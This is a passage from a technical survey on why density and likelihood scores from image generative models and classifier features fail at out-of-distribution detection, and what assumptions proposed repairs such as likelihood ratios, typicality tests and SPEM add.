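None of the four accounts predicts that detection will improve steadily as a model assigns higher likelihood to ID data. On the typical-set account, even an exact model would assign higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. On the estimation-error account, an exact model would detect perfectly if the supports are disjoint, but a very good model might not. If local pixel patterns are the cause, the effect of improving a model depends on what it gets better at. A flow that gets better at predicting a pixel from its neighbours will also assign higher likelihood to house numbers. On the geometric account, simple images have a high density but little probability around them, so a model can generate excellent images and still assign high likelihood to simple ones.

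Li and colleagues tested this by training RealNVP models of various sizes on CelebA and using CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The models with the worst likelihoods were poor detectors, but the AUROC also eventually fell as the likelihood improved. The conflict between likelihood and detection was clearer in a simpler density model, the Gaussians used to compute the Mahalanobis score, fitted to the features of an ImageNet classifier. As they replaced the estimated covariance step by step with the identity matrix, the model fit the ID data increasingly poorly, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose at every step.

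A model that fits the ID data worse can detect OOD data better, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose ID data follow $N(0,1)$, OOD data follow $N(2,1)$, and the model is $N(\mu,1)$. The best fit is $\mu=0$, which gives an AUROC of 0.855 because the detector also flags large negative numbers, which are rarely OOD. Moving $\mu$ towards $-\infty$ makes the fit arbitrarily bad but raises the AUROC to 0.921, the best possible value. The same shift would make detection far worse than chance if the OOD data were centred at −2, so the designer has to know where the OOD data are to benefit from it.

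Diffusion models, which generate much better images than flows, can fail in a similar way. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and generates new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it in many steps. Its training loss approximates a bound on the likelihood, so a detector can use the loss as a score. Li and colleagues tested such a detector using a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet. It worked reasonably well on the plants and animals of iNaturalist but failed badly on the surface patterns of Textures. When they added noise to texture images, the model often reconstructed them accurately, although it had never trained on that dataset. Diffusion models work differently from flows, so coupling layers cannot be the whole explanation. In both kinds of model, the ability to restore local detail apparently carries over to unfamiliar images.

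*EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar problems for diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10. The likelihoods of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images overlapped heavily. Another common score, the size of the predicted noise, was lower for SVHN house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images, so it also ranked the two datasets in the wrong order. The paper's alternative measures how uncertain the model is about the clean image behind a noisy one, by adding up the largest eigenvalues of the covariance of the possible clean images. In the paper's experiments, this separated CIFAR-10 from both CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and improved on the best earlier method by up to five percentage points of AUROC.

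Shoushtari and colleagues prove that a denoiser trained on ID data has a larger average error on OOD data than a denoiser trained on OOD data would. This does not establish their claim that the ID denoiser must have a larger average error on OOD data than on ID data. In the example with the two 100-dimensional clouds, when noise with variance 1 is added to every coordinate, the best ID denoiser halves each noisy value. Its expected squared error on OOD points is 31.25, which is more than the 20 that a denoiser built for those points would reach, as the proof requires, but less than its own error of 50 on ID points. Narrow data are easier to denoise, just as they are easier to assign a high likelihood. The covariance score does not help in this example either, because it has the same value for every input.

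## What an exact density still leaves undecided

Many of the failures discussed so far involve models that describe the ID data imperfectly. In *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh argue that a detector with the exact ID density could still fail, for reasons unrelated to training, architecture or the number of dimensions.

Suppose ID data follow $N(0,1)$ and the designer accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%. The detector could flag everything beyond ±1.96, everything above 1.645, or everything within 0.063 of zero. Each rule flags 5% of ID inputs, so the false-alarm rate is no basis for choosing between them. Density-based detectors use the first rule because the density is lowest in the two tails. Le Lan and Dinh question whether low density is a good reason to call an input unusual.

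### Density depends on the coordinates

One can record the same photograph as brightness values or as the logarithms of those values. Either version can be computed from the other, so they contain the same information. A perfect classifier for one version also works perfectly for the other if the inputs are converted first. Le Lan and Dinh think the same should hold for detectors. Their invariance principle is that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, a continuous and invertible change of representation should not affect which inputs a detector flags.

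Detectors that threshold a density violate this principle. If an invertible map $f$ converts $x$ into new coordinates, the change-of-variables formula that flows use gives the density there as

$$p_{f(X)}\big(f(x)\big) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

The density falls where $f$ stretches the space and rises where $f$ compresses it. For $N(0,1)$, the density is 0.399 at $x=0$ and 0.0044 at $x=3$, so $x=3$ looks far more unusual. Now let $z = \Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of $N(0,1)$. The two points become $z=0.5$ and $z=0.9987$. The slope of $\Phi$ at any $x$ equals the density at $x$, so the formula divides the density by itself and gives 1 at both points. The ID data are now uniform between 0 and 1, so the density no longer makes $x=3$ look more unusual than $x=0$.

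The same approach works in any number of dimensions. Replacing the first coordinate with its CDF value, the second with its CDF value given the first, and so on, spreads the ID data evenly over a unit cube. A test based on the typical set does not help either. The log-density is zero everywhere in the cube, so every input has exactly the average log-density and counts as typical.

Changing coordinates can also make a failing detector work. In the earlier example of two 100-dimensional clouds, ID data come from $N(0,I)$ and OOD data from $N(0,0.25I)$. The exact ID log-density averages 37.5 nats higher on the OOD points, so flagging low densities fails. If we instead describe each point by its distance $r$ from the origin and 99 angles, the density gains a factor of $r^{99}$ and a factor that depends only on the angles. The angles have the same distribution in both clouds, so the second factor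 doesn't change the average difference in log-density. OOD points are on average half as far from the origin, so the first factor lowers their log-density by $99\ln 2 \approx 68.6$ nats relative to ID points. ID points now have the higher log-density by about 31 nats on average. The points and their distributions haven't changed, and the density is exact in both coordinate systems.

### Maps that produce any ranking

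Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable map can give every point whatever density one likes. Let $s(x)$ be the desired density, which must be continuous and stay above some positive number. The map leaves all coordinates unchanged except the last, which becomes

$$f_D(x) = \int_0^{x_D} \frac{p_X(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt.$$

The slope of this function is $p_X/s$, and dividing $p_X$ by that slope gives the density in the new coordinates, which is $s$. To reverse the ranking for $N(0,1)$, for example, we can choose $s(x) = 1+x^2$, which makes the new density 1 at $x=0$ and 10 at $x=3$. The map does this by compressing the whole number line into an interval about 0.66 long, and it compresses the tails most. An adversary who controls the representation could also pick 5% of ordinary inputs and give them a tenth of the density of all others. A density threshold and a typical-set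 test would then both flag exactly those inputs.

Le Lan and Dinh show that, in two or more dimensions, a designer cannot prevent this by requiring the representation to have a known distribution, such as the standard normal that flows aim for. For any two points inside the support, there is a continuous invertible map that swaps them and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. To build it, they first make the distribution uniform and stretch the space until a ball containing both points fits inside. They then rotate the ball so that the two points change places, with the angle of rotation shrinking to zero at the surface. This rotation preserves volume, so the distribution stays uniform, and reversing the first steps restores the original distribution. So a designer who knows only that the new coordinates follow $N(0,I)$ does not know which photographs end up near the centre.

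These maps are artificial, but Le Lan and Dinh also give an example in ordinary pixel values. They draw 15,625 coloured pixels. Nearly all are close to black and spread evenly over a cube of colours 10 units wide. About one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The white and grey pixels each come from a cube 1 unit wide. The black cube has a thousand times the volume of the white one, so black and white pixels have the same density, and the grey pixels have a tenth of it. A density threshold therefore flags a grey that hardly differs from the black around it and accepts the white pixels, which visibly stand out. Flagging the grey is defensible, since it is the rarest colour. But white stands out because it looks so different from the other colours, and density does not measure that difference.

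### Whether a detector has to be invariant

The invariance principle excludes more than density thresholds. In two or more dimensions, a detector that satisfies it and uses only the ID distribution must flag either every point inside the support or none. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the ID density is positive at every possible input, so every possible input is in the support. For any two points inside the support, some map swaps them without changing the distribution. The detector still flags the same set of inputs, because the distribution is the same. But the principle requires the flagged set to move with the map, so the detector must flag both points or neither.

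One can conclude from this either that the ID distribution alone never justifies a detector or that the principle is too strict. A defender of density-based detection can argue that it is too strict. In classification, labelled examples show how a representation relates to the task, while a detector trained without labels has only the representation. But people chose that representation for good reasons. Pictures with similar pixel values usually look similar, and a detector may use this as prior knowledge. Garov and Chaudhuri's gap condition, for example, also depends on the coordinates, because it assumes a distance between ID and OOD inputs.

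Le Lan and Dinh partly agree. They accept that the representation has a role and recommend building prior knowledge into detectors explicitly, but they object that designers rarely justify the representation they use. Pixel values depend on how manufacturers tuned their film and sensors and on how the makers of a dataset shrank its images, and hardly any of these decisions were made with detection in mind. They add that using more meaningful features does not remove the problem, because one can stretch and compress the axes of those features too. The disagreement is therefore about whether a particular representation contains the right knowledge, and knowing the ID density does not settle that.

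*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022) examines how much the choice of coordinates matters in practice when searching for unknown particles in collider data. Linear changes of coordinates, such as a change of units, preserve the ranking of densities because they stretch the space equally everywhere. Nonlinear changes can alter the ranking. With ID data from $N(0,1)$ and OOD data from $N(1,1)$, flagging low densities gives an AUROC of 0.64. Applying the map $\Phi(x)$ to the data lowers it to 0.5, and applying $\tanh(x+2)$ instead lowers it to about 0.25, because that map puts the highest ID density close to the OOD data. Kasieczka and colleagues trained a flow on a two-dimensional version of this problem and saw the same pattern. An autoencoder, which compresses inputs and scores them by how badly it reconstructs them, behaved similarly.

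They then tested simulated collisions, using the masses of two particle jets as inputs. Physicists often take the logarithm of such masses before analysis, which multiplies the density by the product of the two masses. A flow trained on ordinary collisions selected the 1% of events with the lowest density, once using the masses and once using their logarithms. The two selections had only about 20% of their events in common. The effect on detecting a simulated new particle was smaller than in the example with normal distributions, but the scores still changed. Both representations are common, so the difference does not depend on a contrived map.

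The argument does not apply directly when an OOD input lies outside the ID support, because its density is then zero in any coordinates. A detector that flags exactly these inputs satisfies the invariance principle. Zhang and colleagues think the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN do not overlap. Le Lan and Dinh are more sceptical, because adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images would make the density positive everywhere.

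The other exception is discrete data. Inputs then have probabilities instead of densities, and relabelling an input does not change its probability. But somebody still has to decide which inputs count as the same. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dogs and 10 breeds of cats. If half the pictures show dogs and all breeds of a species are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times less probable than each cat breed, so every dog looks much more unusual than any cat under a model of breeds. Modelling only whether a picture shows a dog or a cat would work better for finding other animals, but one has to know the detector's purpose to make this choice.

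Typicality involves a similar choice, because it depends on which statistic one measures. For $N(0,I)$ in 100 dimensions, the origin is atypical in its distance from the centre, since nearly all samples are about 10 units away, but typical in the average of its coordinates. The point whose coordinates are all 1 is at the typical distance, but its average is ten standard deviations from the mean.

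### The missing OOD density

A detector that knew the OOD density as well would not face these ambiguities. Let $p$ be the ID density, $q$ the OOD density and $\alpha$ the share of test inputs that are OOD. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{OOD}\mid x) = \frac{\alpha\,q(x)}{\alpha\,q(x)+(1-\alpha)\,p(x)} = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{p(x)}{q(x)}}.$$

This probability increases with the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, and the share $\alpha$ does not affect the ranking of inputs. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik (2022) also justify the ratio with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which states that no test with the same false-alarm rate has fewer misses than one that thresholds this ratio. The ratio therefore gives the highest possible AUROC. It also satisfies the invariance principle, because a change of coordinates divides $p$ and $q$ by the same factor,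 which cancels. This is why a classifier that Kasieczka and colleagues trained to separate ordinary data from a mixture with 10% OOD data did equally well in all coordinates.

Knowing $p$ exactly does not determine the ratio. In the earlier one-dimensional example, which comes from Li and colleagues, ID data follow $N(0,1)$ and OOD data follow $N(2,1)$, so the ratio is

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = e^{2x-2}.$$

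The ID density $p$ is 0.0044 at both $x=3$ and $x=-3$. If half of all inputs are OOD and the OOD data are centred at 2, the probability of being OOD is 0.98 at $x=3$ and 0.0003 at $x=-3$. If the OOD data were centred at −2 instead, the two probabilities would swap. A detector that uses only $p$ must treat both points the same way, so it will be badly wrong at one of them.

The ratio also explains why the best-fitting model was not the best detector in this example. A model whose mean is far below zero fits the ID data very poorly, but it ranks inputs by the value of $x$, as the ratio does.

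Flagging low densities is a ratio test with a constant $q$, an observation that Zhang and Wischik credit to Bishop's 1994 paper. For images, a constant $q$ means that every combination of pixel values is equally likely, so a typical draw from it is coloured static. With an exact ID density, flagging low densities is therefore the best possible way to distinguish ID photographs from static, but it is not guaranteed to be the best way to distinguish them from house numbers.

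The problem with coordinates is another form of the same gap, because choosing coordinates for a density threshold amounts to choosing an OOD distribution $q$, though people usually don't notice they are doing it. If $q$ is constant after a map $f$, then in the original coordinates it is proportional to the factor by which $f$ locally stretches space. For $z=\Phi(x)$ this gives $N(0,1)$, which is the ID distribution itself, so all scores are equal and there is nothing to detect. For the map that produced the density $1+x^2$, the implied $q$ is proportional to $p(x)/(1+x^2)$. This is more concentrated around zero than the ID data, so flagging inputs near zero is correct for that $q$.

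Zhang and Wischik fit classifier uncertainty into the same scheme. A detector that flags inputs for which the predicted class probabilities have high entropy $\mathcal{H}(x)$ is a ratio test with

$$q(x) \propto e^{\mathcal{H}(x)}\,p(x).$$

This $q$ is the ID distribution with more weight on ambiguous inputs. With ten classes, an input that the classifier cannot label at all gets ten times the extra weight of one it labels with certainty. But $q$ is zero wherever $p$ is zero, so it includes no inputs outside the ID support. For example, an airplane shown to a cat–dog classifier would not be part of the OOD distribution for which this detector is optimal.

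Zhang and Wischik conclude that the likelihood ratio is a principled method rather than a trick for patching failed density models. This is correct if $q$ describes the inputs that will turn up, but the designer usually does not know $q$, so methods that estimate a ratio must use a substitute.

### Densities fitted to a classifier's features

A popular choice is to keep the density threshold but apply it to the features of a classifier, in the hope that they reflect what a picture shows better than pixels do. The Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues, with its Gaussian for each class, is an example. If $u_i$ are the eigenvectors of the shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and $\lambda_i$ the eigenvalues, the squared distance of a feature vector $z$ from a class mean $\mu$ is

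$$(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) = \sum_i \frac{\big(u_i^{\top}(z-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

Each eigenvalue is the variance of the ID features in one direction, so the score measures deviations in standard deviations. As *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) emphasises, a small deviation can change the score a lot in a direction where ID features hardly vary. Linear changes to the features have no effect, because $\Sigma$ changes with them. But the inverse ID covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ is only one possible weighting, and *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) writes the distance with a general matrix in its place.

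A squared distance that corrects for variance gives every direction the same influence, so variation in irrelevant directions can hide a shift in the relevant ones. Suppose there are 512 independent features with variance 1, and OOD inputs differ from ID inputs only by a shift of four standard deviations in one feature. The squared distance averages 512 for ID inputs and 528 for OOD inputs, but its standard deviation is more than 30 in both groups, so the AUROC is only about 0.64. A detector that used only the shifted feature would have an AUROC above 0.99.

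Li and colleagues measured the size of this problem for four ImageNet classifiers, two ResNets and two vision transformers. They projected the features onto the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 principal components, the directions in which the combined ID and OOD features vary most, and kept the number that gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This improved the AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average. Choosing the components this way requires OOD examples, so a designer could not do it in advance. The components chosen for one OOD dataset also did not suit others. For the smaller vision transformer, using the 32 components that worked best on ImageNet-OOD made detection of Textures and iNaturalist worse than using all the features.

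Li and colleagues also tested two methods meant to suppress irrelevant directions using ID data alone. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all ID features, and ViM combines features with logits. On ImageNet-OOD, both methods either made little difference to the vision transformers' detection performance or worsened it, while the components chosen with OOD data improved it in every case.

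Selecting directions cannot recover information that the features lack. Le Lan and Dinh's argument concerns invertible maps, which preserve all information, but a classifier may discard information that isn't needed to tell its classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and then showed it dogs. The classifier was 95% accurate on its own three classes, but the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting dogs. Cats and dogs look different in the images, but the network was never trained to distinguish them.

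To estimate how much information the ImageNet classifiers' features lacked, Li and colleagues trained an oracle, a linear classifier that learns to separate ID from OOD features using examples of both. They tested it on held-out examples and called the remaining error, one minus its AUROC, irreducible. The oracle could not cleanly separate the harder OOD datasets from the ID data. For the vision transformers, choosing the right components brought the Mahalanobis score's AUROC close to the oracle's, so irrelevant directions accounted for nearly all of the error that a better score could have removed.

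Calling this error "irreducible" is too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier. On the two 100-dimensional clouds with the same centre, a linear classifier would do no better than chance, while a detector that flags points close to the centre makes almost no mistakes. A nonlinear oracle might therefore have a lower error. The experiment does show that the features do not separate the datasets linearly, even when OOD examples are available.

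Larger models reduce the error only slowly. Li and colleagues compared twelve models on ImageNet-OOD, up to DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer. The oracle's error for this model was still over 5% (an AUROC below 0.95). For every model, the best of six ordinary detectors, trained without OOD examples, did worse than the oracle. Much of the difference disappeared when Li and colleagues used OOD data to choose the components, so irrelevant directions were still a problem in the larger models.

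### Whether the Gaussians should fit better

If the Mahalanobis score's weights are unsuitable for a particular OOD dataset, a less accurate description of the ID features can improve detection. This would explain why detection improved in the earlier experiment, where Li and colleagues changed the fitted covariance into the identity matrix. With the identity matrix, the score is the Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean. Directions with little ID variance then lose their extra weight, which helps if those directions are mostly irrelevant to distinguishing the OOD data from the ID data.

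*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) examines classifiers whose ID features vary mainly in directions that do not distinguish ID from OOD inputs. The useful signal may then lie in low-variance directions. The Mahalanobis score weights these directions heavily, but designers often add a multiple of the identity, $\lambda I$, to the covariance to make the inverse stable, which limits the weight of any direction to $1/\lambda$. For example, if the ID standard deviation in some direction is 0.1 and an OOD input deviates by 0.5, this adds 25 to the squared distance without the extra term, but only about 0.25 if $\lambda = 1$. *Beyond the Class Subspace* does not claim that every possible score would miss the signal.

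Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, report a case where a better Gaussian fit accompanies better detection. They studied why the Mahalanobis score works well for some ImageNet models and badly for others that classify just as accurately. With thresholds that accept 95% of ID images, a SwinV2 transformer with 87.1% ImageNet accuracy missed 58.2% of the images in NINCO, a dataset of unfamiliar classes. A different vision transformer with only 84.5% accuracy missed 31.3%.

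The difference was linked to the length of the feature vectors. In high dimensions, vectors from a Gaussian have nearly constant length, but the lengths of the SwinV2 features varied widely within and between classes. Images with short feature vectors got low distances whether they were ID or OOD, so the detector accepted them. Single-colour images often produce short vectors, and the score failed on many of these supposedly easy images.

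Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians. For the SwinV2 model, this reduced misses on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 models and five OOD datasets, average misses fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Three models that had failed on 5, 10 and 14 of 17 synthetic image types failed on none after the change. Only three of the 44 models did not improve on average, and two of these were vision transformers whose feature lengths already varied about as little as a Gaussian predicts.

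The SwinV2 model's normalised features also matched the Gaussian assumptions better, with thinner tails and more similar variances across classes. This does not contradict the covariance experiment, because Li and colleagues kept the features and changed the model fitted to them, while Müller and Hein changed the features. Dividing each feature vector by its length discards the length and changes which images are close to each other, so the better fit may not be the only reason detection improved. If OOD images differed from ID images mainly in the length of their feature vectors, normalising would make them harder to detect.

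## Proposed repairs and the assumptions they add

Normalising feature vectors is one of many repairs that researchers have proposed after working out why a score fails. The case for such repairs is strong, because the impossibility proofs rely on contrived OOD data and a failing model may still contain the information a detector needs. For example, a flow whose likelihoods give an AUROC of 0.064 on CIFAR-10 versus SVHN separates the two datasets very well but ranks them the wrong way round. In *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) raised the AUROC to 0.973 with the same kind of flow by scoring its outputs differently, without using labels or OOD examples.

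But every repair adds an assumption about how OOD data differ from ID data, and some pairings break it.

### Likelihood ratios against a background model

Ren and colleagues proposed an early correction in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019). Zhang and Wischik describe its reasoning. An image $x$ consists of a background $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$, which are independent, so $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. The background can dominate the likelihood even though it contains little information about what the picture shows. To remove it, the designer trains a second model on ID images in which a random share of the pixels has been replaced. The replacements should destroy the object but preserve the statistics of the background. The score is

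$$S(x) = \log p_{\text{bg}}(x) - \log p_\theta(x),$$

where $p_{\text{bg}}$ is the second model, and high values mark an input as unfamiliar.

Suppose the background contributes −900 to the log-likelihood of a CIFAR-10 photograph and the semantic part −100, while a house number gets −600 and −150. The house number has the higher total, −750 against −1,000. If the background model matches the full model's values for both backgrounds and gives each semantic part −120, subtracting the full model's log-likelihood from the background model's gives −20 for the photograph and +30 for the house number. The higher score correctly marks the house number as the outlier. The correction therefore depends on both models assigning the same log-likelihood to the background of an unfamiliar image, although neither was trained on such images.

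Kim and Yoon tested this ratio and several other repairs on ResFlow, a flow built from invertible residual blocks. The table gives AUROCs for the plain likelihood, the ratio, and a correction for image complexity.

| Pairing (ID to OOD) | Likelihood | Background ratio | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.026 | 0.851 | 0.794 |
| CIFAR-100 to SVHN | 0.028 | 0.795 | 0.733 |
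| CelebA to SVHN | 0.016 | 0.446 | 0.800 |
| CIFAR-10 to CelebA | 0.635 | 0.702 | 0.625 |
| Fashion-MNIST to MNIST | 0.880 | 0.972 | 0.881 |
| SVHN to CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.964 | 0.991 |
| SVHN to CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.942 | 0.989 |
| SVHN to CelebA | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| CelebA to CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.183 | 0.574 |
| MNIST to Fashion-MNIST | 0.979 | 0.087 | 0.341 |

The ratio greatly improves detection when CIFAR images are in-distribution and SVHN is out-of-distribution, but it makes a good detector almost always wrong when the model is trained on digits and tested on clothing. Digits on a black background and clothes that fill most of the frame have little background in common, so there is little reason to expect the background terms to cancel.

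Even the success on CIFAR-10 to SVHN depends on the implementation. Morningstar and colleagues used Glow models, replaced 15% of the pixels instead of Kim and Yoon's 20%, and got an AUROC of 0.064, the same as with the plain likelihood. The two methods also gave almost identical results on every other OOD dataset they tried with CIFAR-10, so subtracting the background model apparently did not change the ranking. They suggest that the method may need the autoregressive models that Ren and colleagues used, which predict an image one pixel at a time.

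### Correcting for complexity

The complexity correction of Serrà and colleagues, from the paper on input complexity mentioned at the start, needs no second trained model. It measures how many bits $L(x)$ a general-purpose compressor such as PNG needs to store the image, and uses the score

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p_\theta(x) - L(x).$$

The first term is the number of bits the model would need to encode the image, so the score compares the model with the compressor. Suppose a photograph takes 10,000 bits under the model and 16,000 under PNG, while a house number takes 7,000 and 11,000. The house number has the higher likelihood, but its score is −4,000 and the photograph's is −6,000. The house number now looks less familiar because the model saves fewer bits on it, relative to PNG, than on the photograph.

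This assumes that an image's complexity raises the model's bit count and the compressor's by similar amounts. If the compressor's count rises faster, the correction is too large and complex images look in-distribution. This may explain why the correction lowers the AUROC from 0.979 to 0.341 when the ID data are digits and the OOD data are pictures of clothing, which are more complex. The correction does almost no harm when the ID data are SVHN and the OOD data are CIFAR-10, even though the OOD images are again more complex, so a designer cannot predict the outcome just from knowing which dataset is simpler.

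### Typicality tests

A typicality test flags log-likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. Its score is the distance from the ID average:

$$S(x) = \big|\log p_\theta(x) - \mathbb{E}_{P}[\log p_\theta]\big|.$$

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed the test for batches of inputs, but it can also score single inputs, though less reliably.

The test works very well on the two clouds in 100 dimensions, $N(0,I)$ for ID data and $N(0,0.25I)$ for OOD data. Without its constant, the log-density averages −50 for ID points and −12.5 for OOD points, with standard deviations of 7.1 and 1.8. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore flags points whose log-density differs from −50 by more than about 14, and practically all OOD points do.

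The point $(10, 0, \dots, 0)$ has log-density $-10^2/2 = -50$, exactly the ID average, so it gets the lowest possible score and the test accepts it. Yet the chance that an ID point has any coordinate this far from zero is about $10^{-21}$. The test would miss every input from an OOD distribution that produces only such points, on randomly chosen axes. It therefore relies on the added assumption that OOD inputs have an unusual log-likelihood, which is false for these points.

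The test also works on some pairs of real-image datasets and fails on others. With ResFlow, it reached an AUROC of 0.887 on CIFAR-10 to SVHN and 0.949 on CelebA to SVHN. Unlike the ratio and the complexity correction, it also worked on MNIST to Fashion-MNIST (0.969). But it scored only 0.363 on CIFAR-10 to CelebA, where the faces' log-likelihoods were generally closer to the CIFAR-10 average than those of CIFAR-10 images were. Morningstar and colleagues got 0.848 on the same pair with Glow, so whether the assumption holds can depend on the model as well as the datasets.

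They also prove a bound for the test. If $H$ is the entropy of the ID distribution $P$ and $q$ is the density used for scoring,

$$P\big(|-\log q(x) - H| > \epsilon\big) \le \frac{D(P\,\|\,q)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_P[\log q(x)]}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The bound implies that a model that fits well and gives ID inputs similar log-likelihoods raises few false alarms. It does not depend on the OOD distribution, so it does not limit how many OOD inputs the detector misses.

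### Density-of-states estimation

Density-of-states estimation extends the test to several statistics. The name comes from physics, where the density of states counts how many configurations of a system have a given energy. Morningstar and colleagues compute statistics $T_1(x), \dots, T_D(x)$ for every training image and estimate the density $\hat g_d$ of each statistic by placing a small bump at each observed value and adding up the bumps. The score is

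$$S(x) = -\sum_{d=1}^{D} \log \hat g_d\big(T_d(x)\big).$$

Adding the terms treats the statistics as independent. A variant avoids this assumption by fitting a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training values of all the statistics together.

For Glow, Morningstar and colleagues use three statistics: the log-likelihood and the two terms that add up to it, the density of the latent vector and the volume term. Splitting the sum matters because differences in the two terms can cancel. If ID images typically have terms of −4,000 and 9,000 and OOD images −5,000 and 10,000, both have a log-likelihood of 5,000, and a typicality test on the total cannot separate them. They found such a case in CelebA to CIFAR-10, where the ordinary typicality test had an AUROC of only about 0.6 but the datasets were easy to tell apart on a plot of the two terms.

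The method catches the point $(10,0,\dots,0)$ if the largest coordinate is among the statistics, since the largest of 100 standard normal coordinates is usually about 2.5. But suppose we make OOD points by drawing from $N(0,I)$ and sorting each point's coordinates from smallest to largest. ID points are almost never in sorted order, so the two distributions are very different. Yet every statistic that ignores the order of the coordinates, such as the length, the largest coordinate or the average, has exactly the same distribution for both, so adding more statistics of this kind would not help.

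The assumption is therefore that OOD data change at least one of the chosen statistics. The AUROC on CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 was 0.569, so CIFAR-100 images apparently change them very little. Mirrored CIFAR-10 images gave 0.507, but failing to detect them is harmless because a mirrored photograph is still an ordinary one. Upside-down images gave 0.533. On SVHN to CIFAR-10, the method did about as well (0.988) as the plain likelihood (0.990).

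### Adding noise to dissimilar images

Kim and Yoon's own repair, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), builds on their experiment with noisy house numbers, in which higher entropy lowered the likelihoods of the OOD images. For OOD data $Q$ in $d$ dimensions and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that the average log-likelihood of ID data exceeds that of the noisy OOD data by at least

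$$\frac{d}{2}\log\Big(e^{2\mathbb{H}(Q)/d} + 2\pi e\,\sigma^2\Big) - \mathbb{H}(P) - D(P\,\|\,P_\theta).$$

This bound grows with $\sigma$, but a detector cannot single out the OOD images for noise.

Adding the same noise to every input does not necessarily help. In the example with two clouds, the average ID log-density is 37.5 nats below the OOD average. Noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate lowers both averages by $50\sigma^2$, so the gap stays the same. If only OOD points receive the noise, the two averages are in the correct order once $\sigma^2$ exceeds 0.75. The correction comes from the difference in noise, so the detector needs some other signal to decide how much noise to add to each input.

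SPEM gets this signal from ResNet-152, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. It stores the classifier's features $h(x_i)$ for all ID training images, after capping unusually large values. For a test image it finds the highest cosine similarity $\lambda$ to any stored vector, and then adds noise:

$$x' = x + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim N\big(0,\ ((1-\lambda)\alpha)^2 I\big).$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$, the setting in the main experiments, an image with similarity 0.9 gets noise with standard deviation 0.04, and one with similarity 0.6 gets noise with standard deviation 0.16. The flow then computes the likelihood of the noisy image.

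SPEM's AUROC was at least 0.92 on all ten pairings in the table above. It was 0.992 on CIFAR-10 to SVHN, 0.983 on CIFAR-10 to CelebA and nearly 1 on MNIST to Fashion-MNIST. No other likelihood-based method in the comparison did well on all ten, but SPEM was also the only one that used a classifier trained on ImageNet.

Kim and Yoon also tried a variant that discards the test image and gives the flow only the noise, with $\alpha = 0.1$. It did about as well as SPEM, and slightly better on the harder pairings, scoring 0.994 on CIFAR-10 to SVHN and 0.944 on Fashion-MNIST to MNIST. They conclude that entropy affects a flow's likelihoods more than image content does. The experiment does show that the flow gives stronger noise a lower likelihood.

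It also shows that the detection signal comes from $\lambda$. The noise depends on the image only through $\lambda$, so the flow receives no other information about the image. Its likelihood falls as the noise grows, so the flow in effect measures $\lambda$ indirectly. Using $\lambda$ directly as the score matched or beat the noise-only variant on all ten pairings and full SPEM on nine. On the tenth, SVHN to CIFAR-100, SPEM was ahead by only 0.0003. Kim and Yoon do not claim that SPEM outperforms similarity alone. For these pairings, then, SPEM is better described as a detector based on ImageNet features than as a repair of the flow's likelihood.

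One experiment tested whether the flow can contribute anything by replacing the real similarities with random numbers that separated ID from OOD inputs with an AUROC of about 0.76. With SVHN as the ID data, SPEM then scored between 0.78 and 0.82 on three pairings, so the flow did contribute. But the likelihood without noise scores at least 0.995 on the same pairings. When the similarities are poor, the noise therefore hides useful likelihoods as well as misleading ones.

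SPEM adds the assumption that OOD images are less similar to the ID images in the classifier's feature space. This assumption fails for rotated digits, on which SPEM had an AUROC of 0.618 with MNIST as the ID data. Its AUROC was 0.703 on shifted digits and 0.992 on digits with altered brightness. All three changes normally leave the label valid, so how well SPEM detects a change does not indicate whether the classifier's prediction would still be usable.

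### Learning a better score for text

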